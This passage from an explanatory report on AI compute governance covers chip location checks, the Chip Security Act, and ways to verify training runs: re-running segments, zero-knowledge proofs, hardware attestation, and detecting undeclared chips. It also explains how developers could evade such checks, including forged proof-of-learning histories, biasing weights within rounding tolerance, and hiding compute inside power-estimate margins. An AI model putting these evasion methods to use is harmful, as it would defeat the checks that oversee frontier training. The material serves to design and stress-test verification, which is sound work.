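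Abuse by a legitimate authority is harder to prevent with engineering. A government that can see and limit all large-scale computing could use that power against political opponents or foreign competitors. Baker and colleagues recommend applying verification only to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Petrie and colleagues also consider permanently guaranteeing some uses, regardless of later rules. Such limits would protect most users, but they would fail if the controlling states all wanted the same abuse.

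On balance, the case for signed location checks is much stronger than the case for remote control. A location check reveals little, cannot stop a chip and would make smuggling more expensive. Licensing and FlexHEG could enforce a treaty that location checks cannot, but they would also give somebody power over a large part of the world's computing. It makes sense to build prototypes and attack them now, and to wait until they have survived serious attacks before deciding whether to use them.

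### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the American bill closest to these designs. As introduced in May 2025, it would have required covered chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law, according to the text on congress.wiki. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote, while the sponsor's announcement, *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, reports a 42–0 vote.

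The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's account. Nvidia's decision in November to require some customers to use location software makes his account more believable, at least for the simpler forms of tracking.

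By 9 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, along with two other export-control bills. One of those two would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The package was not yet law, but the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

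The Chip Security Act may require less new technology than its supporters hope. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would accept facility inspections or company statements as alternatives to location pings. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would cost the government only $12 million through 2031. Inspections could detect large numbers of missing chips without any change to the hardware. But if chipmakers can comply that way, the law will give them little reason to build the protected keys that a stronger location check needs.

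## Methods for proving what a training run did

An inspector who finds every registered chip in its declared building still doesn't know what the chips have been computing. The developer may claim that its largest run stayed below an agreed limit, or that it kept certain data out of the training set. It could prove this by handing over its weights, data and code, but no developer wants to give those to a rival. Researchers are looking for ways to prove such claims while keeping this material secret.

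For now, regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a possible systemic risk if training it took more than about 10²⁵ operations. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) points out that developers report their own totals.

### Recording a run and repeating parts of it

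One approach is to make the developer record the run as it happens, so that somebody can check the record later. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that works like this:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the work and hashes the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. It stores the hash where the owner cannot change it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the data, the settings and regular checkpoints.
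3. The developer gives the verifier hashes of the transcript. These fix its contents without revealing them.
4. The two sides check together that training in the way the transcript describes really produces the weights that the chips recorded.
5. The verifier then checks the transcript against the rules, for example by adding up the computation.

The weights can be used to check whether the transcript describes the real run. They consist of billions of numbers that depend on the data, the settings and the order of the steps, so a developer would find it very hard to invent a different history that produces the same weights.

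A verifier can check a training run by recomputing random segments of it, just as a developer can recompute random steps to look for sabotage. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) does this with small models. The trainer saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each segment, combines the checkpoints' hashes in a tree and publishes the hash at the top. The verifier picks random segments only after the trainer has published this hash. For each segment, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the recorded end checkpoint.

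Suppose the developer has fabricated 1% of the segments and the verifier checks 300:

- chance that all 300 are genuine: 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%
- chance of catching at least one false segment: 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The length of the run hardly affects this result, so 300 checks are also enough for a run ten times as long. But sampling often misses a few isolated changes, so it suits limits on computation better than bans on data. A developer that reports half the steps it took has to invent many segments to cover the missing progress, while forbidden documents can fit into a single segment.

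To prove that a particular document is not in the dataset, the developer can hash every document, sort the hashes and commit to the sorted list. If the hashes 47 and 53 are neighbours on the list, no document with the hash 50 can be in the dataset. But changing one comma gives a document a new hash, so this method rules out only exact copies. To prove a broader claim, such as that the data contain no instructions for making weapons, the developer has to show that it ran a suitable filter on every document.

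The verifier also has to choose the length of the segments. Take the trillion-parameter model from earlier, with checkpoints of 14 TB and a 90-day run of 518,400 steps:

| Segment length | Storage for all checkpoints | Share of the run that 300 checks repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 73 petabytes | 5.8% |
| 10 steps | 726 petabytes | 0.6% |

Short segments take less computation to check but more storage. *SciCheck* saves space by sampling segments to check after each pass through the data and deleting the rest. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides fine-tuning into blocks of layers as well as steps and stores only what crosses the boundaries between blocks, so a verifier can repeat one block without running the whole model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that this made training 11–36% slower.

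Whoever repeats a segment of a training run needs its weights and data, which is a problem if the verifier is a foreign government. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests repeating the segment in a data centre that both sides have checked, where the computation stays private. The data centre would hold pieces of several countries' best models, so it would need at least as much protection as the developers' own sites.

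### The room that rounding leaves for cheating

The rounding differences that complicate checks on a model's answers also affect training, so an honest re-run rarely gives exactly the same weights. For example, the order of addition matters on a computer that keeps only three digits:

- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because rounding removes each 0.4
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

The differences can grow from step to step, so the verifier has to accept results that are close enough. Nguyen and colleagues use this measure:

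relative error = distance between the re-run's result and the recorded endpoint ÷ distance the weights moved during the segment

They set the tolerance by repeating segments of the verifier's own training run.

A dishonest developer can use the tolerance to push the weights slightly in a direction it wants. Suppose the tolerance is 1% of a segment's weight change and the run has 10,000 segments. Ordinary rounding errors point in random directions and mostly cancel out, so together they move the weights by about 1% × √10,000, or one segment's worth of training. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to 100 segments' worth while every segment still passes, although later training may undo part of this. A verifier should therefore compare the errors from different segments and look for a common direction.

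Removing the variation would be better. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order makes training exactly repeatable, with 1.6–8.2% overhead for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The verifier could then require identical hashes. Exact repeatability is harder to achieve for larger models, because developers often split each layer across several chips. Existing settings that make training repeatable in this arrangement reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64–89%, so somebody would have to write new software.

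### Forged proofs of learning

Both Shavit's proposal and *SciCheck* build on proof of learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats part of the logged training. This could help settle who trained a disputed model, since a thief who has only the finished weights should not have the training history.

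Nguyen and colleagues recount that later researchers found they could forge a training history with less computation than honest training requires. A forger can start with the finished weights and invent a series of checkpoints linking them to a random starting point, spaced so that each gap is smaller than a fixed tolerance. The forger then chooses data that barely change the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights stay close to both the segment's first checkpoint and the next false one, so the segment passes.

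Newer schemes make this harder in several ways:

- *SciCheck* measures the error relative to the distance moved, so tiny steps no longer help the forger.
- The trainer has to publish hashes during the run, before it knows which segments the verifier will choose.
- In *OVIG* (2026), the model's owner publishes hashes of the dataset, starting model and training rules in advance. These determine the order of the data, so the trainer cannot choose convenient data afterwards.
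- *Training Witnesses* (2026) checks that each recorded update starts from the weights where the last one ended.

These repairs deal with known tricks but don't rule out new ones. Shavit calls it "plausible" that a second convincing transcript would be very hard to find, but doesn't prove it. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to fool partial re-runs as an open problem. *SciCheck* is also vulnerable if the verifier fixes the total number of draws and reveals them gradually, presumably because a trainer who has seen the last draw can safely fabricate the rest.

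The tests so far are small. Nguyen and colleagues used three networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters and 2,700 training runs, and wrongly rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. They also tried to detect cheating from gradient statistics, without repeating any training. This exposed strong tampering but could not distinguish a real run from a fabricated one that copied genuine statistics. A regulator should therefore not accept logs and loss curves as proof that a run took place.

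### Proving a step with mathematics

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier never needs the weights or the data. The developer first turns the training step into equations. Take a model with a single weight *w* = 3, which learns from an example with input *x* = 2 and target *y* = 8. It predicts 6, so the error is −2. The gradient is the error times the input, or −4. With a learning rate of ¼, the new weight *w′* is 4. The equations are:

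- *p* = *w* × *x*
- *e* = *p* − *y*
- *g* = *e* × *x*
- 4 × (*w* − *w′*) = *g*

The developer commits to the secret values and proves that they satisfy all four equations. If it claimed a new weight of 5, the last equation would fail, because 4 × (3 − 5) is −8.

A real training step needs far more arithmetic. Running a 7-billion-parameter model once on 2,048 tokens takes about 10¹³ multiplications, not counting the backward pass that computes the gradients. Most of this work consists of long sums of products, and the sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds. The following example has four terms and uses arithmetic modulo 17. Let *f*(*a*, *b*) = 3*a* + 2*b* + *ab*. The prover claims that the four values of *f* with *a* and *b* each equal to 0 or 1 add up to 11.

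1. The prover adds the two values of *b* together and sends the formula 7*a* + 2. The verifier tries *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 and gets 2 + 9 = 11, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value for *a*, say 5. The formula gives 37, which is 3 modulo 17.
3. The prover sends *f*(5, *b*) = 15 + 7*b*. The verifier tries 0 and 1 again and gets 15 + 22 = 37, which is also 3.
4. The verifier picks a random *b*, say 4, and the formula gives 43, or 9. The prover opens its commitment at this one point, and the verifier confirms that *f*(5, 4) is 9.

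A prover who falsely claims that the sum is 12 has to send a wrong formula. The wrong and correct formulas describe different straight lines, which meet at no more than one point, so in each round the verifier's random choice has at most a 1-in-17 chance of missing the error. Real systems use around 2²⁵⁴ possible values instead of 17. A sum of a trillion terms takes 40 rounds.

Some functions in a neural network are awkward to write as sums and products. For these, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct answers.

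Each proof uses the committed weights from the end of the previous step as its starting weights, which links the steps. The system can then fold many proofs into one. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked a combined proof for 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds. Producing the proofs took 17 to 31 seconds per step, so 10,000 steps would take about two days or more.

### The largest proof so far

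Public proofs of training steps have covered models with up to 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2025) proved single steps of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. Each step used one example. On one A100 GPU, the proofs took 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds.

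Xia and colleagues measured the same system again in November 2026, under its later name VeriLoRA:

| Length of the training example | Proof for a 7-billion-parameter model | Compared with the ordinary step | Proof for a 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 38 seconds | 5,000 times as long | 45 seconds |
| 512 tokens | 76 seconds | 9,000 times as long | 95 seconds |
| 2,048 tokens | 253 seconds | 11,100 times as long | 327 seconds |

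One of the three researchers also worked on the original system, so this test is not fully independent, but some of the results are worse than those first reported. Liao and colleagues reported that checking a proof took under four seconds, while the new measurements range from 12 to 47 seconds.

Proving only a random sample of steps still takes too much computation for frontier training. If proving a step takes 10,000 times as much computation as running it, then proving 300 steps takes as much as running 3 million, nearly six times the whole 90-day run. Nobody has shown that the ratio stays the same for a trillion-parameter model trained on thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a full training run would take about 500,000 times the original computation.

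These proofs also have limitations that faster hardware won't fix. They use exact whole-number arithmetic, so they check an approximation of the GPU's rounded calculation. They hide the weights and data but usually reveal the training method, which developers often guard as closely as their weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the method is part of what the verifier checks. *zkLoRA* also relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Commitments built from hash functions avoid that risk but make the proofs larger.

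### Proving less

A developer can avoid most of the computation by proving only how the finished model performs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a proof, which uses text that the auditor chooses. The developer commits to the weights before seeing the text, so it cannot train the model to pass. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, regardless of how long the model had been trained.

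Testing the model could show that it refuses certain requests. An unusually good score on a forbidden document would suggest that the developer had trained on it, but a normal score would not prove that the document was absent from the training data. Testing also gives no information about how much computation the developer used.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove what happened in the actual training run. During training, the cluster would publish hashes of selected intermediate results, while devices on the network recorded the traffic between servers. An auditor would later pick random steps for the developer to repeat, and the developer would prove that a sample of the actual GPU arithmetic matched both records. The researchers estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a working version would take about three years.

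The 2–10% figure does not include producing the proofs. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. That excludes much of current frontier practice. The plan is still more promising than trying to prove every step, because the hashes take little compute and nobody can create trustworthy ones after the run. A developer could start saving them now, before anyone has decided how to check them.

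### Letting the hardware sign

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the mathematics by trusting the hardware. In property attestation, a trusted execution environment runs the training program and signs hashes of the program, its inputs and its output. The verifier learns that a particular program turned one committed dataset into a particular model, but doesn't see the dataset or the model.

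These statements can form a chain. The first might show that a filter produced a clean dataset, the next that the developer trained a model on that dataset, and the last that this model passed a safety test. Such a chain is a practical way to support a claim that training excluded certain data, provided the verifier trusts the filter.

Large datasets stay on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could change them after they are checked but before they are used for training. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it. Training reads records in random order, so the system multiplies the hashes, which gives the same result in any order. For example, the product of hashes 3, 5 and 7 is always 3 modulo 17. Each hash also includes the record's position, which stops the owner from supplying one record when the program asks for another.

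Chantasantitam and colleagues tested the system on an Intel server with one H100. Training GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, took 425 minutes instead of 401. Fine-tuning models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters took around 1–2% longer. Work on the dataset slowed much more. Calculating statistics for a collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74% longer. The paper reports this as 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the new total. These figures leave out the slowdown from confidential computing itself, since the comparison runs used it too.

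PAL\*M checks its protocol with a formal verification program but excludes physical attacks like TEE.fail, which an AI developer proving its own compliance could carry out in its own building. It is therefore better suited to a company that rents its machines from a cloud provider than to a state that owns them.

| | Recording and re-running | Zero-knowledge proof | Property attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
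| What the verifier must trust | The machine that repeats the segments, and the absence of a cheap forgery | The cryptography and the proof software | The chipmakers, and that nobody has tampered with the chips |
| Cost | Storing checkpoints and repeating a sample | 5,000 to 11,100 times the ordinary step for a 7-billion-parameter model | About 6% for training GPT-2, more for preparing data |
| Secrecy | The checking machine needs the weights and data | Hides weights and data, but usually not the method | Hides weights and data if the hardware is secure |
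| Largest scale shown | Fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model, in *Trusting What You Cannot See* | One LoRA step of a 13-billion-parameter model | Full training with 124 million parameters, LoRA fine-tuning with 8 billion |

Recording and re-running looks like the best option for frontier training today, because its cost depends mostly on storage and the size of the sample. It needs a neutral site for the checking, which two governments could build without waiting for a breakthrough in cryptography. Zero-knowledge proofs would be better if they became about a thousand times cheaper. That may happen, since work on proving models' answers is moving quickly. Xia and colleagues cite a company, Attestable, that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one H100.

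### Chips that nobody declared

If a developer proves that a run on 60,000 of its 100,000 accelerators followed every rule, the other 40,000 could still be training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues therefore have the verifier check separately that the developer described its declared work correctly, that known data centres did no other work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Their 2025 proposal has six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

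A network tap copies the traffic between servers. The verifier works out what traffic the declared job should produce and looks for anything extra. Frontier training is hard to hide from a tap because thousands of chips have to exchange gradients at every step. But the tap doesn't capture traffic between chips inside one server, and nobody has fully solved how to match captured traffic to a particular computation.

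*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also uses taps as the main source of evidence. It proposes examining random samples on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a later alternative. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 proposal, addresses the simpler question of whether a site is doing frontier training at all. It argues that the work of answering users' requests naturally divides into separate compartments, while frontier training does not. A verifier who confirmed that a site's work was divided this way could rule out frontier training without learning what the site was doing.

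Power meters provide a check on the total. If the declared jobs should use 60 megawatts and the accelerators draw 96, the developer has something to explain. The difficulty is that a developer can claim its software is inefficient. Suppose estimates of the power a job needs can be wrong by 10%. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, this margin could hide the work of 10,000. If each can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of its maximum speed for 90 days:

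- 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

That is three times the EU's threshold. Power data alone would therefore miss a very large run, although the traffic from a hidden run on 10,000 accelerators would also have to evade the network taps.

Inspectors can look for undeclared work on individual chips, using the random snapshots in Shavit's design. Take a run that needs 115,000 days of work by one H100, at a company with 100,000 of them. If the company finishes it in 30 days, it uses about 3.8% of its chips. With an average of one snapshot every ten days, 95% of those chips will have recorded at least one:

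- chance that a random chip holds evidence: 3.8% × 95% ≈ 3.6%
- chips to inspect each month for a 90% chance of finding evidence: ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.964 ≈ 63

An owner can tamper with the logging, but Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave damage that an inspector can see. Shavit estimated that finding a run of this size anywhere in the world would require 232 inspectors to check 232,000 chips a year, assuming a world total of 10 million faster chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The plan depends on logging firmware that chips do not yet have, and on a way to exempt other work, such as climate modelling, without creating a loophole.

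Relying on whistleblowers requires no new hardware. The chance that someone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If each person has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 insiders has an 87% chance of being exposed that year, while one with 20 has an 18% chance. A government can lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. The same measures would also weaken the interviews, so the two layers are less independent than they look.

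The layers are also at very different stages of development:

| Layer | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Secure boot and confidential computing, both in commercial use | Protection against the chip's owner, and a reliable way to identify the work |
| Network taps | Designs | Suitable devices, and a tested way to match traffic to declared work |
| Power meters and other sensors | Re-running methods for checking the declared work, tested mostly on small models | Accurate estimates of the power each job needs |
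| Whistleblower programmes | Precedents in other fields | Evidence that they would work against a determined state |
| Interviews with staff | Precedents in other fields | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Existing agencies | Findings that other countries can check |

Baker and colleagues suggest pilot projects and red teams to fill these gaps faster. A sensible pilot would put taps and meters on one cluster, let a red team try to hide a training run there, and publish how often the team succeeded.

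None of this equipment helps with a data centre that the verifier does not know about. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, which is feasible because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. However, hundreds of thousands of untracked chips had already been sold by 2023. To find those, the verifier has to rely on intelligence work, informants and satellite images. A secret site with 10,000 accelerators needs about 10 megawatts of power and a way to get rid of the heat, which may reveal it. The same accelerators spread over fifty ordinary data centres would be much harder to find.
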